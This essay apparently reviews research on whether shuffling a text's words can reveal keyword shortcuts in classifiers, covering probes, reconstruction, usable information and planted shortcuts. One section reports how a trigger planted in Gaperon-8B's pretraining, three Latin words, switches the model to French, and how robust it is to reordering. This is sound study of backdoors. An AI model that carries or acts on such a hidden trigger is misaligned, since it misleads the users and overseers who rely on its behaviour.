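People can often identify the subject of a sentence without seeing its word order. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) cites experiments in English and Russian in which participants saw two nouns from a simple sentence, without their order or context, and successfully guessed which was the subject and which was the object.

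They then looked for the same information in BERT and GPT-2 by training a separate probe on each layer's internal numbers to distinguish 864 subjects from 864 objects in ordinary sentences. They divided the test nouns into typical ones, whose role a probe could predict from the word alone, and atypical ones, for which the word alone was misleading. The probes were accurate for typical nouns from the first layer, but became accurate for atypical nouns only in later layers, after the model had combined each noun with its context.

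To check that word order was responsible, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped subjects and objects to make sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef". Although the original and swapped sentences contain the same words, the probes on the higher layers classified the nouns in both with high accuracy.

Even a mild shuffle removed much of this information. When no word moved more than two places, new probes still did well on typical nouns but scored close to chance, about half right, on atypical ones. A probe that used only the noun itself would get nearly all the atypical cases wrong, so something else, perhaps the other words or the noun's rough position, must still have helped, though not enough to recover the role reliably.

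Typical sentences are far more common than atypical ones, so an average over ordinary text mostly reflects sentences whose meaning a reader could guess without the word order. Shuffling a random sample of reviews has the same problem. Reporting results separately for texts with guessable and unguessable meanings would help, though a classifier may not use everything a probe can find.

### Putting the words back in order

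Recovering a sentence takes more than guessing its subject. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) describes a method that uses a language model to search for the most probable order of a text's unordered words. Its tests used GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks that includes the film reviews and question pairs in Pham and colleagues' experiments. Random shuffling lowered performance on nearly all the tasks, but the loss was small or absent when the language model first inferred an order.

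This result weakens premise 2, because the words evidently contained most of what was needed to rebuild a usable text. It also suggests that classifiers do not fully rebuild scrambled text by themselves. If they did, random shuffling would not have hurt their performance, and a second model's reordering would not have improved it.

Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, tested reconstruction directly. They started with small GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained only on scrambled text, so that the models could not draw on earlier experience of normal English. They then trained the models on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and original sentences for each type of scrambling, and measured two things:

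- Exact recovery is the share of sentences that the model restored perfectly.
- The link score compares grammatical links, such as the link between "not" and "dull", in the output and the original. It is 1 if all the links match and 0 if none do.

The short test sentences came from transcribed speech and averaged about 12 words. The long ones came from books and averaged about 47.

| Type of scrambling | Short: exact recovery | Short: link score | Long: exact recovery | Long: link score |
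|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | 23% | 0.51 | 1% | 0.14 |
| Shuffle within groups of three tokens | 17% | 0.53 | 25% | 0.77 |
| Reversal after a random point | 29% | 0.67 | 52% | 0.84 |

Before reconstruction, the fully shuffled short sentences had a link score of 0.18, so the models recovered many relations between words even when they did not restore the exact sentence. They failed to reconstruct fully shuffled long sentences. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the output for these as fluent but not faithful to the original, though "fluent" is generous given its high perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and it was 1,398 for these reconstructions, compared with 129 for normal text.

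These figures probably understate what current large language models can recover. The models in the experiment were small, were trained on little normal English, and had to reassemble split words as well as sentences. The effect of length is still informative, because the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of words. A classifier is unlikely to reconstruct a long scrambled review word for word, but it may not need to, since long reviews usually contain many words that indicate the writer's opinion.

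*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on text in which the letters inside each word were scrambled but the words stayed in their original order. GPT-4 restored such sentences almost perfectly, removing 95% of the difference from the original even when all the letters were out of place. When it answered questions about news passages with fully scrambled letters, it kept 87.8% of the benefit that the normal passage gave over a passage of random letters. Because the words stayed in order, the experiment provides no evidence about whether a model can recover lost word order.

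### How much information does word order add?

The reconstruction experiments test whether a model can recover the original text. Another approach is to measure how much less useful a text becomes for making predictions. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, did this with a quantity called usable information, which is the improvement that a text *X* allows in the best available prediction of an outcome *Y*:

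*I*(*X* → *Y*) = *L*(without *X*) − *L*(with *X*)

Here *L* is the lowest average loss that any predictor of a chosen kind can achieve. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the predictor gave to the correct outcome. O'Connor and Andreas illustrate why the kind of predictor matters with a hashed password, a code that computers can easily make from a password but can't feasibly reverse. The code narrows the possibilities to a few passwords in principle, but it contains no usable information because no efficient program can find them.

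They trained models with GPT-2's design to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. In each experiment, they altered a stretch of 512 tokens and measured how well a model predicted the text that followed. They trained a new model for every alteration, so that a worse prediction would reflect missing information rather than unfamiliar input. The share of usable information that an alteration removes is

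*A* = [*L*(altered) − *L*(original)] / [*L*(none) − *L*(original)]

where "none" means that the model did not see the earlier stretch at all. The loss was different for the first 256 tokens after the altered stretch and for the next 256:

| Alteration to the earlier text | Loss, first 256 tokens | Loss, next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle blocks of three words across the whole stretch | 31% | 50% |
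| Shuffle blocks of three words within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle words within each block of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the preceding text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling words within each sentence removed 55% of the usable information for the more distant tokens. The paper's abstract puts the loss from such shuffling below 15%, which is hard to reconcile with this result. In the table, only some of the gentler alterations show losses that low.

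The last row helps separate the effect of topic from that of the specific words. The replacement text was usually on the same topic but used different words, and substituting it removed more than half the usable information. For the nearer tokens, this removed even more than shuffling all the words did. A text's words therefore convey a good deal beyond its general topic, even when shuffled.

These percentages are shares of a small benefit, since lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. The experiments tested next-word prediction, and O'Connor and Andreas warn that other tasks might give very different results.

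The measure is easy to adapt to classification, with the label as *Y*. Suppose that half of a set of film reviews are positive, so a predictor without access to the text has a loss of 0.69. Suppose also that a classifier trained and tested on normal reviews has a loss of 0.15, and one trained and tested on shuffled reviews has a loss of 0.20. Shuffling would have removed (0.20 − 0.15)/(0.69 − 0.15), or about 9%, of the usable information about the label. Nearly all the evidence for the label would be available from the words, regardless of order, so a classifier could assign the same labels to shuffled reviews without relying on any shortcut.

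### How long must the intact stretches be?

Keeping short phrases intact can preserve much of the information that a full shuffle removes. Wang and Wei studied this in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), using chain-of-thought text, the reasoning a language model writes before answering. They had one model write the reasoning, altered it, and then had the same model or another one read the altered text and answer the question. The models came from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families.

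In one of their eight set-ups, the answering model scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, without any reasoning and 84.2% with the original reasoning. Shuffling whole sentences barely mattered, at 83.5%. Shuffling all the words reduced the score to 69.6%, so the words in random order still provided more than half the benefit. To measure how much of the remaining benefit short blocks restore, Wang and Wei define a gap-recovery score:

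*GR*(*n*) = [Acc(*n*) − Acc(words shuffled)] / [Acc(sentences shuffled) − Acc(words shuffled)]

Acc(*n*) is the accuracy when blocks of *n* words are shuffled. The score is 0 if accuracy is no higher than with single words, and 1 if it is as high as with whole sentences. Accuracy with blocks of three was 78.3%, so the score was (78.3 − 69.6)/(83.5 − 69.6) = 0.63. The score was 0.45 for blocks of two, 0.84 for blocks of five and 0.97 for blocks of eight.

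Wang and Wei report that the shortest blocks that recovered at least half the gap were two or three words long in most set-ups, and often five for mathematics. Recovering half the gap is a lenient standard. In one set-up with hard mathematics problems, blocks of 20 words recovered only 88% of it, so some of the necessary information must have depended on longer stretches of text.

Wang and Wei also ruled out several simple explanations. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little difference, and Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only 6 to 8% of the time.

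Their most relevant result for text classification is that the models needed much longer blocks when the question was shuffled instead of the reasoning. A review is more like the question, because the classifier has to interpret it, while chain-of-thought text is an aid that may repeat the important points several times. The three-word result is therefore a poor guide to how much of a review's meaning survives in short phrases.

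### What happens to scrambled sentences inside a model?

If scrambling left the meaning intact, models might represent a scrambled sentence much as they represent a paraphrase. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) tested this with 750 sentences and a pool of 16 models, including BERT, Llama and Mistral models. For each pair of models, Wu and Khosla measured the distances between the sentences' internal representations in each model, then correlated the two sets of distances. A correlation of 1 means both models arrange the sentences the same way.

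The average correlation was 0.47 when both models read the original sentences. It fell to 0.44 when one model read paraphrases instead, to 0.22 when it read scrambled sentences, and to 0.21 when it read shuffled lists of only the content words. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals almost as well as intact sentences did, and better than paraphrases. In deeper layers, paraphrases matched better than scrambled sentences, so those layers evidently respond to more than which words are present.

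The drop to 0.22 may largely reflect the loss of sentence form, so it doesn't necessarily mean that scrambling destroyed half of the meaning. In a related experiment, Wu and Khosla changed who did what to whom, for example by turning "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president". The correlation barely moved, although any reader would notice the difference. It therefore can't be used to show that scrambling destroys this part of the meaning.

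Changing the negation had a much larger effect, lowering the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. But these pairs did not contain the same words. One example replaced "Nobody" with "A person", so the change in vocabulary could explain part of the fall. Wu and Khosla argue that it doesn't explain all of it, because the effect grew through the middle layers.

When both models were given the same shuffled lists of content words, taken from another set of sentences, the correlation was 0.38. Models therefore agree to a fair extent about unordered words, and the fall to 0.22 probably occurred partly because only one model was given shuffled text.

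### The dispute over shuffled pretraining

Researchers have also disagreed about whether a model needs normal word order while it learns a language. Sinha and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa models on shuffled sentences, then trained them and a normally pretrained model further on normal text for each task. The models pretrained on shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 percentage points lower on average. Another model had no position codes at any stage, so it had to treat every text as a bag of words.

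| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No position codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.3% | about 91% | 87.8% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 92.5% | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Do two sentences with similar words mean the same? (PAWS) | 94.5% | 89.7% | 57.2% |

Many of the PAWS pairs differ by swapped words, so a bag-of-words model has almost no information to classify them with. It scored 57.2%, about the same as a model with no pretraining (56.6%), while the model pretrained on shuffled text scored 89.7%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps mainly by teaching a model which words occur together. They acknowledge that a model might learn whatever word order it needs during later training on normal text.

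Ravishankar and colleagues replied that the shuffled text still contained the clues to order described earlier, from whole words, surviving pairs and sentence lengths. They tested whether the models had learned anything about order by training a simple classifier to predict, from the final layer's numbers for two words, which word came first in a normal sentence. The classifier was right 80 to 82% of the time for the normal model, 65 to 72% for the model pretrained on shuffled sentences and 50 to 53% for the model without position codes.

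Among the harder tasks tested, shuffled pretraining lowered scores by an average of only 1.75 points on two, but by 8.1 points on a group that depends more on context. That group included problems such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the model must decide who "he" is. The words alone don't favour Sid over Mark, so the answer depends on who explained the theory to whom.

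The two sets of results are compatible. A model pretrained without normal word order can do well on many standard tasks and still do noticeably worse on tasks that require word order. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) found only slight differences between normal and shuffled pretraining on word analogies. It lists three possible reasons for such results: the tasks may not need word order, the models may not rely on it, or the shuffling may leave the essential order information intact. It says none of these has wide support from tests yet.

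The dispute bears on premise 2 only indirectly. The clues that Ravishankar and colleagues found are faint regularities across a large body of shuffled text. A model has to train on such text to pick them up, and an ordinary film review classifier does not. The model without position codes provides more useful evidence, because its scores indicate how much each task requires word order. Those scores probably underestimate what the words alone allow, since that model also benefited little from pretraining.

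### When is an unchanged label no fault?

Whether a label should survive shuffling depends on the task. In much topic classification, the words are enough to determine the label, whatever their order. A report that mentions a striker, a referee and a late goal is still about sport when its words are shuffled, so a classifier that still labels it "sport" has made no mistake. However, the classifier could still be relying on a shortcut, such as the name of a newspaper that covers only sport.

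Tasks like PAWS, or deciding from a legal report which company sued the other, are at the other extreme. The same words can require different labels depending on their order, so a classifier that ignores word order must get some texts wrong.

Film reviews fall in between, because only some of them need word order to convey their sentiment. "A dreadful, tedious film" is negative in any order, while the sentiment of "the film is good and not bad" depends on which word "not" applies to. A single same-prediction rate mixes both kinds, so an experimenter should separate them before interpreting it. A good classifier should have a high rate on the first kind. On the second kind, a high rate is evidence that the classifier uses word order too little, but not that it relies on any particular keyword.

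### Checking that the meaning is gone

The experimenter can ask people to label the shuffled texts. Asking only whether a text makes sense is not enough, because people can sometimes guess the label of a text that seems like nonsense. The better of the two experts in *UnNatural Language Inference* apparently did this.

This check should use several readers per text, none of whom has seen the original, and let them answer "can't tell". A second group could label the same words in alphabetical order. If both groups are equally accurate, any word order that survived the shuffle by chance probably didn't help the first group. Readers should also answer a question about the content, such as whether the reviewer found the plot slow, because someone may correctly guess that the Cage review is favourable without being able to say what it praises.

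A reconstruction test can cover many more texts. The experimenter gives the shuffled words to a strong language model, asks for several possible originals, and has people label them. If nearly all the reconstructions of a review receive its original label, the words were enough to recover the opinion, even if no reconstruction is exact. The experimenter should also compare each reconstruction's grammatical links with those of the original, because a fluent reconstruction may say something else. Recent or unpublished reviews are best, since the model may have memorized older ones.

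Both checks can miss meaning that a classifier can recover, because a classifier may pick up patterns that people and language models don't. Pairs of texts with the same words and opposite labels avoid this problem, since no method can tell them apart after a fully random shuffle. Such pairs are rare in real reviews, so the experimenter usually has to write them. People should then confirm that both versions read naturally and have the intended labels.

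## Does shuffling keep the shortcut, and only the shortcut?

Word shuffling keeps every word of a text but changes the order. If the shortcut is more than a word, such as a phrase or a position, shuffling destroys it. Premise 1 then fails, and the experimenter may miss a shortcut that the classifier relies on. Shuffling also nearly always keeps too much for a test of one shortcut, because all the other words survive. Premise 3 then fails, and the experimenter may blame the shortcut for a label that some other word produced.

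### Three planted shortcuts

Planted shortcuts, which are artificial cues that researchers tie to a label in the training data, are the easiest to reason about. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted three kinds to evaluate salience methods such as LIME, which score each word by its contribution to a prediction. They didn't shuffle any texts, but they defined the shortcuts exactly enough that we can work out what shuffling would do.

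The shortcuts consist of nonsense tokens that never occur in the original data. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a post also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, call two of them "zeroa" and "onea". With these names, the three rules are:

- **Single token:** a text that contains "zeroa" has label 0, and a text that contains "onea" has label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same rule applies, but only if a third special token is also in the text.
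- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Under the ordered-pair rule, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" has label 0, which means negative, in spite of its praise.

To plant a shortcut, Bastings and colleagues took random texts from a real data set, inserted the tokens at random positions and set each label as the rule required. Adding these texts made the data set 20% larger. For the two rules that involve more than one token, they also inserted a single special token into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that no single token would predict the label. They did this for short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, and trained BERT and an LSTM on each version.

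They then made two checks on a new test set in which every text contained the shortcut. A model trained with the planted shortcut should score close to 100% if it had learned the rule. A model trained on the original data alone should score at chance if nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Across the nine combinations of data set and rule, BERT averaged 99.91% and the LSTM 99.95%, while the models trained without a planted shortcut all scored 50%. On ordinary test texts, learning the shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a normal accuracy test would hardly have revealed it. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap between 50% and nearly 100% is too wide for variation between runs to matter much.

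Shuffling preserves the single token in the form the model uses. The token appeared at random positions in training, so learning its position would not have helped the model classify the texts.

The token-in-context shortcut also survives shuffling, but the distance between its two tokens may cause a problem. Bastings and colleagues never placed them more than 50 tokens apart. Their long film reviews average about 200 tokens, and shuffling a review of that length puts the two tokens more than 50 apart about 56% of the time. That gap is wider than any in the training data, so the model might not apply the rule to those reviews.

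Shuffling completely removes the signal in the ordered pair. In a random order, "zeroa" comes before "onea" exactly half the time, so a classifier that follows the rule perfectly would change its label on half the shuffled texts, the rate expected by chance with two equally common labels. An experimenter would probably conclude that the classifier depends on word order and has no keyword shortcut, even though two nonsense tokens determine every label.

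The shortcut would still show in the results. Among 100 shuffled versions of one text, those with "zeroa" first would all have label 0 and the others label 1. But an experimenter would have to suspect that pair to look for the pattern. A text of 100 different words contains 4,950 pairs, and a search through all of them would turn up many that seemed to matter by chance.

### Ratings, phrases and overlap

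Natural shortcuts can also consist of several words. Bastings and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews learned to largely ignore the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". In Filippova and Ebert's example, "7 out of 10" is enough for a positive prediction even if someone rewrites the rest of the review as a complaint.

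The number 3 alone doesn't indicate a bad review, and Bastings and colleagues point out that the four words in "3 out of 10" stop being predictive if they are far apart or in another order. In a review of 100 different words, the phrase stays intact in 1 of 970,200 random orders. A classifier that relied entirely on such ratings would need another basis for its answer in almost every shuffled review, so its labels might change often.

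Whether a rating survives shuffling also depends on how the reviewer typed it. If the experimenter splits texts at spaces, "7/10" is one unit and stays intact, but "7 / 10" is three units and may become "10 / 7". The same experiment would then preserve the shortcut in some reviews and destroy it in others. The experimenter can prevent this by joining each rating into one unit before shuffling, as with "Nicolas Cage", but this works only for phrases the experimenter has thought of.

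Some shortcuts depend on how two sentences match. Take the pair "The critic who praised the director left" and "The director left". The second sentence appears word for word at the end of the first, but it doesn't follow from it, since the critic is the one who left. A classifier might wrongly answer "entails" for either of two reasons:

- It counts how many words of the second sentence also occur in the first. This overlap survives when the experimenter shuffles either sentence.
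- It looks for the second sentence as an unbroken run inside the first. Shuffling nearly always breaks the run.

Pham and colleagues found attention heads in RoBERTa that link shared words regardless of their position, so these heads fit the first description. A classifier of the second kind would look far more sensitive to word order without being any better at the task. Filippova and Ebert recommend repeating their planting procedure for shortcuts based on overlap or syntax, because results for single words may not carry over.

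### A trigger that tolerates reordering

A fixed phrase doesn't always need its original order. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a text-generating model whose developers planted a trigger during pretraining. When an English prompt ends with three particular Latin words, the model continues in French. Gaperon-8B is not a classifier, but its trigger resembles a planted keyword shortcut in that a fixed phrase leads to a fixed response.

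The trigger's three words can be arranged in six orders. The original order worked 98.9% of the time and four others worked 96.2 to 96.6% of the time, but the exact reverse worked only 69.8% of the time. The average over all six is 92.4%, so a randomly shuffled trigger would usually still produce the response.

Shuffling parts of words had a very different effect from shuffling whole words. The software splits the trigger into nine tokens, three per word, and Kulumba and colleagues shuffled these. The model then favoured French after 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. This measure differs slightly from the success rate used for whole words, but the intact trigger scores about the same on both, so the change of measure doesn't explain the contrast.

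Kulumba and colleagues traced the difference to the model's early layers. Attention heads there seem to first combine the pieces of each word, which requires the pieces to be in order, and then add up the three words' contributions at the last position in the prompt. The order of the words doesn't affect this sum. This doesn't explain why the reversed trigger often failed. They suggest that reversal puts the words in positions that later components aren't adapted to, but this is only a guess.

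This is further evidence for shuffling whole words rather than tokens. With token-level scrambling, an experimenter would have concluded that the response depended on word order, when it depended mainly on each of the three words being intact. But the words stayed side by side at the end of the prompt in every condition. Shuffling a whole text would also scatter them among the other words, and the experiment doesn't show whether the trigger would still work then.

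The trigger and the ordered pair also show that whether premise 1 holds depends on the classifier as well as the data. Under the ordered-pair rule, "zeroa onea" and "onea zeroa" had different labels in training, so the model had to learn their order. Gaperon's training data presumably contained its trigger in one order only. With no examples of other orders leading to a different result, little in training would have made the model sensitive to the order. A phrase that always has the same form in the training data may therefore still work when its words are shuffled, and the only way to know is to test the classifier in question.

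### Which types of shortcut can shuffling test?

Zhou and colleagues, who planted "honestly" in restaurant reviews, sort shortcuts into three classes:

- *Occurrence* means that a particular expression, or one of a set of related expressions, is in the text.
- *Style* means how the text is written.
- *Concept* means which subjects the text discusses, or what opinion it expresses of them.

Zhou and colleagues divided these classes into seven types, planted each type in training data and measured how far BERT's accuracy fell when the test data had the opposite pattern. The table shows these drops for beer reviews in the last two rows and for Yelp reviews in the rest. The last column follows from how they built each cue, but they did not test it.

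| Type | Planted cue | Fall in accuracy (points) | Effect of word shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | "honestly" | 27.0 | Cue survives |
| Synonyms | One of 15 expressions such as "honestly" or "to be honest" | 18.7 | Single words survive, phrases break |
| Category | An opening sentence that names a country or a city | 26.9 | Names of one word survive, but not at the start |
| Register | Formal or casual language | 19.3 | Vocabulary survives, sentence structure does not |
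| Author | The style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 27.1 | Vocabulary survives, sentence structure does not |
| Occurrence of a concept | Remarks on the beer's aroma or on its appearance | 12.4 | Topic words survive |
| Correlation of concepts | Praise or criticism of the beer's aroma | 21.7 | Opinion words survive, but not what they refer to |

The shortcuts that shuffling partly destroys are not minor ones. The author's style misled BERT as much as "honestly" did in the Yelp reviews. In a second data set, where the task was to identify emotions, reversing the pattern lowered BERT's accuracy by 58.8 points for register and 55.0 points for author, compared with 71.2 for "honestly". (Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite the texts in each style, which may have changed other things as well.)

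Style is hard to test by shuffling because it depends on both the words and how they combine. A shuffled imitation of Shakespeare still contains "hark" and "thine" but loses his sentence structure. If a classifier keeps its label after the shuffle, it may be responding to the archaic words. If the label changes, the experimenter can't tell whether the classifier relied on the old-fashioned sentence structure, which would be a shortcut, or on the meaning, which would not.

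The last row of the table is an even harder case. Zhou and colleagues wanted a rating of the palate (how the beer feels in the mouth) and attached comments on the aroma with a matching rating. A classifier could then learn to judge the palate by what the reviewer wrote about the smell. For example, it might read "The aroma is great but the mouthfeel is awful" and wrongly predict a high palate rating. After shuffling, nothing in the text connects "great" with the aroma or "awful" with the mouthfeel, so neither a classifier with the shortcut nor one without it could apply what it had learned about aroma and palate. Shuffling within sentences helps only if the reviewer put each opinion in its own sentence.

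Word shuffling is therefore a suitable test for shortcuts based on single words, names that the experimenter keeps intact, or topics with their own vocabulary. A classifier may still be using any other type of shortcut even if its label changes after shuffling.

### What else survives?

Premise 3, that nothing else could produce the label, is almost never true of ordinary texts. The scrambled Cage review still contains "dull" and "drags" as well as the name. Shuffling preserves all 1,023 combinations of one or more of its ten words, so the result isn't evidence for any one of them over another.

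Even words with almost no content can predict a label. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) removed everything from each text except stop words (very common words such as "and", "of" and "the"), shuffled what was left and trained BERT on the result. The Cage review would become something like "the here not is and".

They also tried a method that only counts words. For each stop word *x*, let *P*(*x*) be its share of all stop words in the positive training texts and *Q*(*x*) its share in the negative ones. A text's score is the sum of log[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] over its stop words, and the method predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Chance accuracy is 50% for every data set in the table.

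| Data set | BERT, full text | BERT, shuffled stop words | Counting stop words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 97.6% | 77.3% | 70.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 94.2% | 68.7% | 64.3% |
| Yes/no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 66.9% | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 85.2% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.4% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Tweets, positive or negative emotion | 98.4% | 57.8% | 58.2% |

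The BoolQ row is the most striking. With only stop words, BERT's gain over chance was more than three quarters of its gain with the full text, though its full-text accuracy was low.

Liusie and colleagues go too far in arguing that any success on shuffled stop words must be due to spurious features. The standard list they used includes "not", "no" and "very", and if people who dislike a film write "not" more often, the word is weak but real evidence of their opinion. Still, the results show that a classifier can predict labels from words that few experimenters would suspect.

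Liusie and colleagues describe the bias towards stop words in BERT trained on full text as mild, and that seems fair. After training on full IMDB reviews, BERT classified only 57.7% of reviews correctly when just their shuffled stop words remained. A network of the same design without pretraining classified 60.0% correctly, although it was less accurate than BERT on full reviews. Stop words probably explain only a small part of the high same-prediction rates on film reviews, but they could decide the prediction when a review's other words are mixed in sentiment.

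Several properties other than words also come through a shuffle unchanged:

- **Length.** Liusie and colleagues give the example of a data set in which positive reviews tend to be longer. A classifier could then use length as evidence, and shuffling doesn't add or remove a single word. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure it.
- **Punctuation and capitals.** If the experimenter splits the text at the spaces, "dull!" keeps its exclamation mark and "DULL" keeps its capitals wherever they land. The number of question marks in the review stays the same too.
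- **Topic.** Words such as "smell" and "colour" remain after shuffling, so a classifier can still use the choice of subject (aroma or appearance) in a beer review as a cue.

Reviews of an actor's films can share a topic as well as his name. If Cage appeared mostly in action films that the reviewers disliked, the classifier could give the same label after shuffling because of the genre, the name or both.

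Planted shortcuts avoid this problem. In the test sets that Bastings and colleagues built, unlike in real reviews, the label depends only on the special tokens. If someone shuffled the texts with the single-token shortcut and the classifier still scored far above 50%, only the token could be responsible. The experimenter would have to measure accuracy, because the same-prediction rate also counts wrong predictions that other words might have caused.

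### Changing several causes at once

Philosophers call an intervention on a cause *X* fat-handed if it also changes something else that affects the outcome *Y* by a separate route. An ideal intervention, according to the philosopher James Woodward, affects *Y* only by way of *X*. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion in the extended cognition debate* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022) draws on Woodward to explain the term in a discussion of whether things outside the skull can be part of a mind.

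Machine learning researchers have adopted the term. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) applies it to a farmer who moves a rice paddy to a new site, which changes its altitude, sunlight and rainfall all at once. If the harvest improved, the farmer could not tell from that which of the three changes had helped.

Shuffling is fat-handed if the experimenter wants to know whether a classifier uses the meaning of a text. It separates "not" from "dull", but it also breaks the grammar, makes the text less fluent and moves the name away from the start. Any of these could change the prediction. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) describes the same difficulty for methods that explain a model's output, where altering the positions of tokens has a direct effect of its own. Gentler rearrangements of the ten words in the Cage review separate some of these causes:

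| Version | Negations | Grammar | "Cage" comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cage is not dull here and the plot never drags" | intact | intact | yes |
| "The plot never drags and Cage is not dull here" | intact | intact | no |
| "Cage is dull not here and the plot never drags" | first one broken | damaged | yes |
| "drags the not Cage never plot here dull is and" | broken | destroyed | no |

If the second version receives a different label from the first, the grammar and negations can't be the reason. The position of the name is a likely reason, though "the plot" has moved as well. If the last version receives a different label, any of the causes in the table could explain it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), which concerns tests of reasoning, recommends keeping every intervention as local as possible and stating exactly which properties change and which stay the same. The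 table lists these properties for one review, and it would be easy to do the same for any shuffling experiment.

Fat-handedness is a problem even when the label doesn't change, because the separate effects may cancel out. Suppose breaking the link between "not" and "dull" raises the log-odds of "negative" by 0.8, since "dull" now reads as a complaint. Suppose moving "Cage" away from the start also lowers them by 0.8, because the classifier responds less to the name there. The prediction doesn't change, so an experimenter might report that the classifier ignores word order, although it responded to two changes in the order.

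Some of this is unavoidable, because English grammar consists largely of word order and nobody can scramble a sentence thoroughly and keep it grammatical. Woodward's framework assumes that an experimenter can set each variable in a causal model independently of the others, which Gillett and colleagues call independent fixability. Word order and grammar don't meet this condition. Gillett and colleagues discuss a similar complaint about wholes and their parts, and report the reply that scientists don't fault an experiment for changing two things that can't be changed separately. By the same reasoning, removing grammar along with order isn't a flaw in shuffling. But a name's position can be changed separately, since the second version in the table moves the name and leaves the grammar intact.

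### When keeping every word is the right design

The best defence of shuffling is that whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the cause under study. If the experimenter only wants to know whether a classifier relies on words regardless of their order, the cause *X* is word order itself. Broken negations and lost grammar are consequences of changing *X*, so they lie on the path from *X* to the prediction and don't count as extra causes. Every word has to stay, including "dull", "drags" and the stop words, because removing some of them would also change the lexical content, and a different label could then be due to the missing words.

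The defence is sound and covers several useful claims. An experimenter can say that a classifier's labels for a set of texts mostly stay the same when the words are shuffled. If accuracy on the shuffled texts is well above chance, the words in random order are enough for the classifier to recover many of the correct labels. An experimenter can also reasonably compare two classifiers on the same texts and say that one depends more on order than the other, as Pham and colleagues did before and after their extra training on swapped words. The effects of shuffling could still cancel out, so "the labels rarely changed" is safer than "the classifier ignores order".

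Shuffling can't establish that a classifier relies on a few keywords, as Taware and colleagues concluded from their same-prediction rates. A bag-of-words classifier might read a 40-word review in which each word adds 0.1 to the log-odds of "negative". The total is 4, which is a probability of 98.2%. Deleting any one word lowers the probability only to 98.0%, so no single word matters much. A second classifier might get the whole 4 from the word "Cage" and nothing from the other 39 words. Neither classifier's label would change under any shuffle. The test would correctly show that neither needs word order, but it would not reveal that only the second relies on a keyword.

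## Does behaviour on scrambled text tell us about behaviour on normal text?

Premise 4 requires the classifier to use the shortcut in scrambled text the same way it does in normal text. This is doubtful because a film review classifier trains almost entirely on readable sentences, so its training doesn't establish how it should handle scrambled ones. It might give most of them the same label, or it might rely on keywords that have little influence in a readable sentence. The same-prediction rate would then measure behaviour that appears only on scrambled text.

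### Default labels and keyword fallbacks

A classifier's default label is the one it gives when it can extract little information from the input. If it labels every scrambled review "negative", its same-prediction rate is the share of original reviews that it called negative. Suppose it calls nearly all original Cage reviews negative because of his name. The rate on those reviews will be close to 100%, and the experimenter may think the name kept the label from changing. If the default were "positive", the rate on the same reviews would be close to zero, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the name has no influence.

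Shuffling can also mislead when a classifier uses keywords only as a fallback. Suppose a classifier uses the full meaning of readable reviews but adds up words of praise and complaint when the order makes no sense. Most labels would survive shuffling because those words agree with the meaning in most reviews, even though keywords alone decided none of the original predictions. Few labels would survive on reviews like "Cage is not dull here and the plot never drags", where the words and the meaning disagree.

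| Response to scrambled text | Reviews in the test | Same-prediction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 50% originally labelled negative | 50% |
| Always "negative" | 90% originally labelled negative | 90% |
| Always "positive" | 90% originally labelled negative | 10% |
| Follows the keywords | Keywords match the original label in 85% | 85% |
| Follows the keywords | Keywords match the original label in 10% | 10% |

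There is some reason to expect a classifier to give scrambled text a default label. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), a network's output often moves towards a constant as inputs become less like its training data, and this constant tends to be close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. If 70% of the training reviews were negative, that would be a 70% probability of "negative" for every text. But this can't fully explain the results on film reviews, because Gupta and colleagues' RoBERTa model was almost as confident on damaged reviews as on normal ones. With a balanced data set, a classifier that always gave this constant would be only about 50% confident on every review.

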